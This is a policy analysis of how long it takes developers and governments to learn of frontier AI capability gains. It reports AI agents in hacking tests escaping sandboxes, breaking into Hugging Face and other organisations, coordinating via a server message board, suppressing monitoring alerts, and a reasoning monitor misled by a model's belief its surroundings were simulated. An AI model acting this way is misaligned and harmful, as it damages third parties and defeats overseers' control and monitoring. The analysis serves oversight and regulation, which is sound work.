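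According to Mills, people at both companies have debated whether to keep frontier models internal instead of releasing them. One proposal would keep the strongest systems inside and sell products built on them for science, mathematics or business. In the earlier interview study, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20 percent expected a public release. One participant called internal-only use a big risk factor because "there's just less information".

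Slower releases also widen the gap if development continues at full speed. In August 2026, OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. That month, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a dangerous model as a safety measure keeps it from the public while the company continues using it to build a stronger one.

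The dated cases don't show a clear upward trend in how long models stay internal. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended, while Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it. The comparison is rough because the two periods start at different points.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides some evidence against a very wide gap as of early 2026. It covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best ones publicly documented by 19 May. This still allows a gap of two or three months. Mythos Preview is consistent with that, since the public knew nothing of the model when METR's assessment began but could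 read its system card well before 19 May. The finding also predates Model 2 and the mathematical results of the autumn.

Developers do, however, have a financial reason to release models sooner, because training is expensive and a model brings in no direct revenue until customers can buy it. 吕 reports preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than 11.5 billion dollars at Anthropic, over fourteen times the figure for a year earlier, and describes investors pressing the company about competition from cheap Chinese models. Yet Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale, accounted for only 11.4 percent of business customers' spending on the company's models. Many customers evidently choose cheaper ones, which weakens the commercial case for releasing the most advanced one.

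Companies also like to be seen in the lead. Participants in the interview study mentioned a culture of boasting about new capabilities, and 吕 interprets the disclosure of Model 2, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier. A government can learn from such boasts that a model exists, but a company can boast about a model without releasing it. It could earn its revenue from cheaper models trained with the help of its best one, and its reputation from published proofs, without ever putting the best one on sale.

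## When the developer itself notices

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside computer systems during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic discovered the break-ins in August and disclosed them on 9 September. No reporting law could have alerted a government before August, because nobody at the company knew about them.

It can be unclear when a company "knows" about a capability gain, because an engineer may see an odd result weeks before anyone with the authority to report it understands what it means. A government normally has to wait for someone with that authority, so the recognition lag includes the time the news takes to reach them.

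### Why a developer can be late to recognise a gain

Tests take staff time and computing power, so developers run many of them at intervals. Suppose a company runs a test every I days, and a capability gain arrives at a random moment between two runs. If the test always detects the gain, the average wait is half the interval. If each run detects it only with probability p, every miss adds another full interval, so:

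average recognition lag = I × (1/p − 1/2)

For a test run every 30 days, the average lag is 15 days if the test never misses, 45 days if it misses half the time, and 105 days if it misses three times out of four. Raising the detection rate from 25 to 50 percent would shorten the average lag by 60 days, slightly more than running the test twice as often would. The formula underestimates the lag because it treats the runs as independent, when testers who give a model the wrong tools one month will probably do so again the next.

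Broad assessments are less frequent than that. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic published its next full report in August, with a shorter update on Mythos Preview in between. The company also tests its models between reports, but a full assessment forces staff to put the separate results together.

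A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI turns off some safeguards in its hacking tests for this reason. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The test measured inclination more than skill, but a company that tested the model only with those additions would have seen very little of the problem.

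Benchmarks become less useful as models approach a perfect score. If one model scores 97 percent and its successor 98, the successor could be slightly better or far better, because the test has no harder questions to separate them. Until someone writes a harder test, staff have to rely on their impressions.

Some gains build up from many small changes. Ten improvements of 10 percent each multiply to a factor of about 2.6, though none of them alone would prompt new testing. Many of these changes, such as better tools, leave the model itself unchanged. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) argues that rules aimed at models may become relatively less effective as non-model gains grow, though it accepts that they will remain relevant. One such gain occurred in the Hugging Face incident, when agents passed discoveries to one another across separate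 test runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, attributes much of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The report's dates are the most detailed public record of how long a frontier developer took to recognise what its own systems were doing.

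| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Days from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents leave the first known unexpected file on an internal server | 91 before |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message asking other agents for help | 69 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, one team notices | 55 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 before |
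| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, responders find the server compromised and take it offline | 15 before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 13 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 7 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 before |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | 1 before |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 0 |
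| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | 1 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes the technical report | 37 after |

OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise the problem earlier. In May, one team saw both the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access. In June, responders traced the alert to a hacking test and knew that agents were using the server as a message board. After the July outage, the company rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Testing then resumed, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

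*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It now plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a test. These are sensible remedies, because its employees had most of the relevant information but had not put it together.

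Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face did not know whose model the agents were using. It had already told law enforcement, which therefore heard of the attack at least four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, though without the detail that would have pointed to a frontier developer. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

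The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and the two companies compared what they knew. They would probably have taken longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not already investigated. Whatever California's law required in this case, OpenAI could not have reported its models' role until it made that connection.

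The recognition lag was therefore nine days counting from the intrusion, or 55 counting from when a team first noticed the agents' behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives roughly ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation, which fits the shorter figure. The 55-day figure is more informative for a government that wants early warning, because by late May someone at OpenAI had evidence that its agents would evade the limits placed on them. The company went public within a day of understanding its role. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the coming weeks, and it published the report 36 days later.

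These dates come largely from OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent review leaves out the warnings in May and June and the company's eventual detection.

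OpenAI also had trouble establishing which models were still running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They then found another version of the model in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Whether the capability was foreseeable

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, though it had good reason to know they were capable of it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that the exact incident would have been hard to predict but the ability behind it was unsurprising. Several independent tests had already shown that frontier models could discover unknown security flaws and use them to break into realistic systems. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated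 corporate network, a job it thought would take human experts several working days.

The behaviour had a precedent. The institute had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the computers running the test, which set off an alert.

The Epoch AI analyst concluded in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* that the attack needed no jump in capability beyond the level already known from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later report partly supports this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 repeated part of the break-in themselves, but the research model, which had no public scores, carried out most of the attack.

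A developer that extrapolated from older models instead of testing each new one would have recognised the gain late. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The paper that introduced ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July, treats the speed at which these abilities emerged as a central finding, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

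Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. The investigators were studying the agents' behaviour and motives, whereas Epoch AI asked only whether the models were capable of such an attack. Both reactions are reasonable, because a developer can measure a capability correctly and still not realise for weeks that its models are using it.

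### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the partner and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

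That first search missed a set of records that contained the January break-in. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR to review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude read. The wider search turned up no further cases of similar or greater severity.

| Model | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it became public | Time to find |
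|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 182 to 242 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | The earliest in April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |

The ranges are wide because Anthropic gave only months for some events. Even the shortest delay is nearly three months, yet the July search took about a day. The delay was long mostly because nobody was looking. Events outside the company prompted both searches: a competitor's announcement in July and an independent review in August. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

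Automated monitoring would have caught some of these cases, though not reliably. When Anthropic later ran its new monitoring systems on the transcripts, those that can block actions as they happen worked well. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that as true.

Anthropic also needed time to understand what it had found. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. By 9 September, 41 days later, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. An official who read only the first account would have received a more reassuring explanation than the one the company later reached.

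These incidents are weaker evidence about how quickly a developer recognises a new ability. In the three cases disclosed in July, the models gained access by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so Anthropic had missed the incidents themselves more than a leap in skill. It had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour before, but its pre-release checks still did not show how severe the problem was.

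A case in Britain shows how short the lag can be when a public body catches unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests and does not have to wait for the developer. The AI Incident Database lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the AI Security Institute, beginning on 26 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and reported the incident on 4 August, nine days after it began.

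### From incidents to capability gains

Most capability gains should be harder to notice than these incidents. A break-in can crash a server, trigger an alert or prompt a victim to ask questions, but a model can become twice as good at designing experiments without any of that happening. OpenAI took 55 days to connect the signs of a break-in, and Anthropic took months to find break-ins recorded in its own files. A less visible change could take longer to notice, which would make these intervals lower bounds.

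Anthropic's models as of 15 July are the closest to a direct example. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At METR's speed-up factor of 1.9, Anthropic would have made about seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

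That figure is not a measured recognition lag. METR found the crossing plausible, not certain, and its staff had been working inside Anthropic since August, so people at the company may have heard the argument well before November. Still, the figure suggests that a developer with unusually good data about its own models can remain unsure for months whether they have passed a threshold it set itself. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR's about how to put it together.

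Companies nevertheless have a strong reason to watch for gains in research ability, because they profit from them. Researchers who use a model every day would notice a large improvement even if it didn't show up on any benchmark. The employees who spoke to Mills had evidently noticed one. Anthropic also treats the details as valuable, telling METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could hardly guard such information without recognising its importance.

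The recognition lag therefore probably depends on the kind of gain. Staff would probably notice a large jump in a model's usefulness for AI research within a few days or weeks, although measuring it could take months. They could take much longer to notice a dangerous skill that brings the company no money, or a tendency to misbehave that appears only in rare circumstances. The incidents of 2026 make a lag of two to eight months plausible for gains of this second kind. Some gains would be of both kinds, since a model that has become better at research may also have become better at evading controls, and staff could notice the first change long before the second.

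The developer also controls how hard it looks for problems. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day of starting to search, and it could have started in May. If a reporting duty begins only when a company knows about a problem, a company that searches less can lawfully report later.

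## Incident reports: what must be reported, and how quickly

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the shorter period a marked departure from California's. For a government trying to learn of a capability gain, the trigger for reporting matters more than the deadline, because no incident rule in US state law requires a company to report that its best system has become far more capable.

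A reporting trigger is the event or finding that starts a law's deadline for filing a report. Laws differ in what the trigger is, how sure the company must be before the deadline starts running, how long it then has, which office receives the report, and whether that office must pass it on. Any one of these rules can leave a responsible official uninformed, even if the company fully obeys the law.

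### The rules side by side

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, but only California's is in force so far. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day. The state's governor signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

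The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for meeting this requirement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
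|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | Learns enough for a reasonable belief that it happened | Learns that its model was involved |
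| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate period |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
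| Onward transmission | Optional | Optional | Optional | National authorities may receive the report directly |
| Later updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

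The 24-hour reports go to whichever police or public safety agency is appropriate for the danger, so the office that handles AI incidents may not be the first to learn of the most serious ones.

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. All three define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10^26 operations, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The EU's AI Act governs models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves its developer's own data centres in the United States.

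Every frontier developer must report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A secretive company that trained a frontier model but sold nothing could skip the report without risking these fines. Safe Superintelligence has a business of that kind.

The state fines are very small for the largest companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in one million dollars about every 11 minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about 1.4 billion dollars, enough to matter to the company.

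A report can also stop at the first office that receives it. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but they are not required to. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office has similar discretion, though it must consider telling the state's attorney general. Illinois requires the company to report to two offices at once, which avoids part of the problem. None of the three laws guarantees that a federal official will see a report.

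California may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California. New York would still require a copy. The public learns very little under any of these laws, because individual reports are exempt from public records requests and each state will publish only an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

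### Why a capability gain is not an incident

The State of California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
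- a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

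Suppose a company's new model can do in a day the research that took its predecessor a month. The model hasn't been stolen, hasn't hurt anyone, and does what the staff ask. The company therefore has no listed incident to report, and the 15-day reporting period never begins. The incident report drops out of the minimum in the formula for the awareness delay, and the government has to learn of the gain some other way.

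The definition can also exclude more alarming events. If foreign spies copied the weights of the world's strongest model, the theft would count as a reportable incident only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A model running outside its developer's control for a week would not count either, if it hurt nobody and the deception clause did not apply. The EU Code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days whether or not anyone is harmed.

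The deception clause is the only reporting trigger in the state laws that requires no actual harm, so it is the closest they have to an early warning. But a model can become far more capable without deceiving anyone, and the clause would not cover that gain. The developer also judges whether a deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides the deception did not, it files nothing, and the state has no document it can use to check that decision.

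California's legislature seems to have wanted more than this. The legislature said one reason for incident reporting is that the government should be able to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. The New York State Senate's text has the same phrase. Neither law includes the emergence of such capabilities in its definition of an incident.

### The Hugging Face incident under California's law

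The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the definition. California's complaint against OpenAI describes an attack by about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

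The state's reading is easy to defend. The agents injured nobody, so OpenAI's loss of control over them did not count. They reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which is far less than a billion dollars in damage. They met part of the deception clause, since they certainly got round OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether they would attack its own systems. But a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. It is more debatable whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three routes to catastrophe that the law names.

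Lawmakers could have used the broader wording of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have been a much stronger candidate for reporting under that definition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. New York's legislature passed wording close to SB 1047's in 2025, but the amendment of March 2026 replaced it with the wording of California's narrower law.

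If the incident had qualified, the deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July under New York's 72-hour deadline and on 4 August under California's 15-day deadline. The company announced its role on 21 July, before either date.

When the reporting period starts could have made a far bigger difference than how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once a company has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' forbidden internet access around 26 May. If that behaviour had counted as an incident, and if the law treated the team's knowledge as the company's, a 72-hour report would have been due on 29 May, 67 days before California's deadline. The earlier start accounts for 55 of those days and the shorter period for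 12. OpenAI would surely have contested both assumptions. Even so, a legislator who could get only one of the two changes passed should probably choose the earlier start.

A reasonable-belief rule still does nothing about a company that avoids looking for incidents. Anthropic's break-ins were in its own records for months, but the company did not learn the facts that would have started the reporting deadline until staff searched. None of the three states starts the deadline on the day a careful developer should have noticed.

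A later disclosure by OpenAI comes closer to falling under the deception clause. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that in early October the company reported discovering that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The clause specifically protects monitoring, but OpenAI would have had to report the discovery to the state only if the agents had used deception and their conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company makes the first judgement on both points.

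### The investigation and the lawsuit

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Those safeguards may not include a wider reporting trigger, and OpenAI was under public criticism, which gave it an obvious reason to sound cooperative. Still, regulated companies rarely ask for more regulation a month after their own accident.

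CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revived parts of a bill the governor had vetoed two years earlier. The order provides for audits and a "kill switch" for frontier systems, according to CalMatters' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026). Audits might reveal some incidents, but an order to agencies cannot change SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "critical safety incident".

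Attorney General Rob Bonta used older and more general powers. His office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The state wants orders changing OpenAI's practices, $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

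The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the state learned of more than 50 incidents through an investigation that followed a single public one. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and the count does not separate trivial lapses from serious ones. But under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets the deception clause, so OpenAI could have kept most or all of these incidents from the state without breaking the law's reporting rule.

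Investigators had the larger number by 16 November at the latest, 118 days after OpenAI first disclosed its role in the attack. Even with a subpoena, their information may be incomplete. According to the complaint, as quoted by Boone, the true extent of the violations "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. His objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to find its own models' break-ins. It also supports a reporting rule that applies to every developer, because a lawsuit extracts information from only one.

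### What the deadlines hide

The table shows how much ordinary progress each deadline hides at three possible speed-up factors.

| Time allowed | Where it applies | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | US states, imminent danger to life | 3 days | 10 days | 1 month |
| 2 days | EU Code, critical infrastructure | 6 days | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| 72 hours | New York and Illinois | 9 days | 1 month | 3 months |
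| 5 days | EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months |
| 10 days | EU Code, death | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 15 days | California; EU Code, other serious harm | 6 weeks | 5 months | 15 months |

At a factor of 3, the top of METR's plausible range for Anthropic today, no deadline hides more than about six weeks of progress, so legislators who expect that pace to last have little reason to shorten the deadlines. At a factor of 10, New York's rule would hide four months less progress than California's. At a factor of 30, even a 72-hour deadline hides three months of progress, and officials would be reading about a system that the company had probably already improved on.

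A continued rise in the pace also matters less when deadlines are short. If the factor starts at 10 and doubles every 30 days, the growth adds only about a day to the progress hidden by a 72-hour delay, but about a month to the progress hidden by a 15-day delay.

The table covers only the reporting lag, which begins once the developer knows. Suppose a company takes 55 days to recognise a problem, as OpenAI did, counting from late May. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours then cuts the total delay from 70 days to 58. At a factor of 10, the progress hidden from officials falls only from about 23 months to 19.

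### The case for narrow triggers and longer deadlines

The findings in California's SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", so it is unfair to fault the reports for not tracking what happens before anyone outside the company is affected. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach of all three states, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

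Harm is also much easier to define than capability. A company knows whether someone has died, but it can go months without settling whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic did. A law that required a report of any "significant capability gain" would invite some companies to file after every training run and others to file nothing.

This is a good argument against vague triggers, but a law can use a measurable stand-in for capability, as the EU's AI Act does with computing power. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, even if nobody has been harmed. The notice shows that a large model exists but reveals little about what it can do. As with the AI Act generally, it is unclear whether the requirement applies to models that stay in-house.

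The argument for longer deadlines is that a rushed company will report too little or get it wrong. Anthropic's experience supports this, because its first account of its models' break-ins was more reassuring than the one it reached weeks later. A report due within 72 hours of the discovery would almost certainly have contained the first version. OpenAI needed 36 days after its first statement to publish a full technical account.

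The state laws partly answer this objection because they require so little. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A company can assemble that in three days. But the laws do not require a developer to follow up. One that learns more "may file an amended report", so an honest first account that turns out to be wrong can stay uncorrected. The EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report, which deals with this problem better than a longer first deadline would.

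Congress passed a 72-hour reporting requirement for cyber incidents in March 2022, but four years later it had not taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, 72 hours to report a "covered cyber incident" to the federal cybersecurity agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Congress left the agency to decide which incidents and organisations the law would cover, and the duty to report begins only when the agency issues a final rule. The agency's 2024 proposal would have applied to more than 300,000 organisations, and industry groups objected that it was too broad. The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline, and in March 2026 it had still not settled the definition of a covered incident.

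California avoided that delay by writing its definition into the statute, and the reporting duty took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. But the definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face incident. New York could combine the two approaches, because its law contains California's definition but also authorises the new office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. That appears to allow a trigger that requires no harm, such as a large jump on an agreed set of tests. The office's rule-making could stall as the federal agency's did, but its rules would cover only a handful of companies, and the existing 72-hour duty would apply in the meantime.

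## Scheduled reports, and what trade secrecy lets them omit

California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal AI use every three months. A capability gain that harms nobody doesn't trigger the deadline for an incident report, but it could still appear in one of these summaries. Whether and when it does depends on the company's schedule and how much the company includes.

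### Summaries of internal use

The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." of its frontier models every three months. The company can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, imposes almost the same duty, but the state's office must agree to any other schedule. New York can therefore reject a yearly schedule, while California would have to show that a year was unreasonable.

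The company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, but lets it decide how often to assess them. Anthropic published its full risk reports for 2026 in February and August. If a company assessed its models only every six months, every second quarterly summary would contain nothing new.

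The assessments also concern catastrophic risk, which can stay low while capability rises. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A summary that covered only the low risk would have been accurate, but an official reading it would have missed the more important news about the threshold.

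Both states' laws require the receiving office to review developers' incident reports, but neither requires officials to read the summaries. A conscientious office will read them anyway, but without a deadline it could take a long time to understand them.

### The cost of waiting for the next report

Suppose a company reports every T days, and a capability gain arrives at a random moment between two reports. The news then waits T/2 days on average and T days at most. The company also needs some number of days, d, to draft each report, and anything that happens during the drafting has to wait for the next one. So:

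average wait = T/2 + d

longest wait = T + d

For a quarterly report, T is about 90 days, so the wait before adding drafting time is 45 days on average and 90 at most. At a speed-up factor of 10, the equivalent of 15 months of ordinary progress would go unseen during the average wait, and 2.5 years during the longest. The table adds an invented drafting time of 15 days and compares four schedules at the same factor.

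| Interval between reports | Average wait | Longest wait | Ordinary progress hidden on average | Ordinary progress hidden at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 19 days | 22 days | 6 months | 7 months |
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 10 months | 15 months |
| 90 days | 60 days | 105 days | 20 months | 2.9 years |
| 180 days | 105 days | 195 days | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |

A company that assesses its models twice a year belongs in the bottom row even if it files every quarter, because the information in a summary is only as recent as the assessment it comes from. At METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, the average quarterly wait of 60 days would hide just under four months of progress, which an official could probably accept.

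Increasing the frequency of reports helps less and less if drafting time stays the same. Going from quarterly to monthly reports saves 30 days on average, but going to weekly saves only about 11 more. A monthly report short enough to draft in three days would arrive slightly sooner, on average, than a weekly one that takes 15 days to draft. This is a reason to ask companies for a few figures often and the full analysis less often.

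More progress goes unseen if progress is still accelerating. Suppose the factor is 10 at the moment of the gain and doubles every 30 days. Under quarterly reporting, even with no drafting time, an average of 2.8 years of ordinary progress then goes unseen before the next report. In a wait of average length, 45 days, only 2.2 years would go unseen. The average amount of unseen progress is higher than that because long waits raise it more than short waits lower it.

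All these figures assume that the company recognises the gain immediately and mentions it in the next report. Any delay in recognising it adds to them.

### Reports at release and at the computing threshold

Both states also require a public report when a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Companies above the revenue threshold must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company may publish these reports on the day of release, after the whole period of internal-only use. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release, would never need one.

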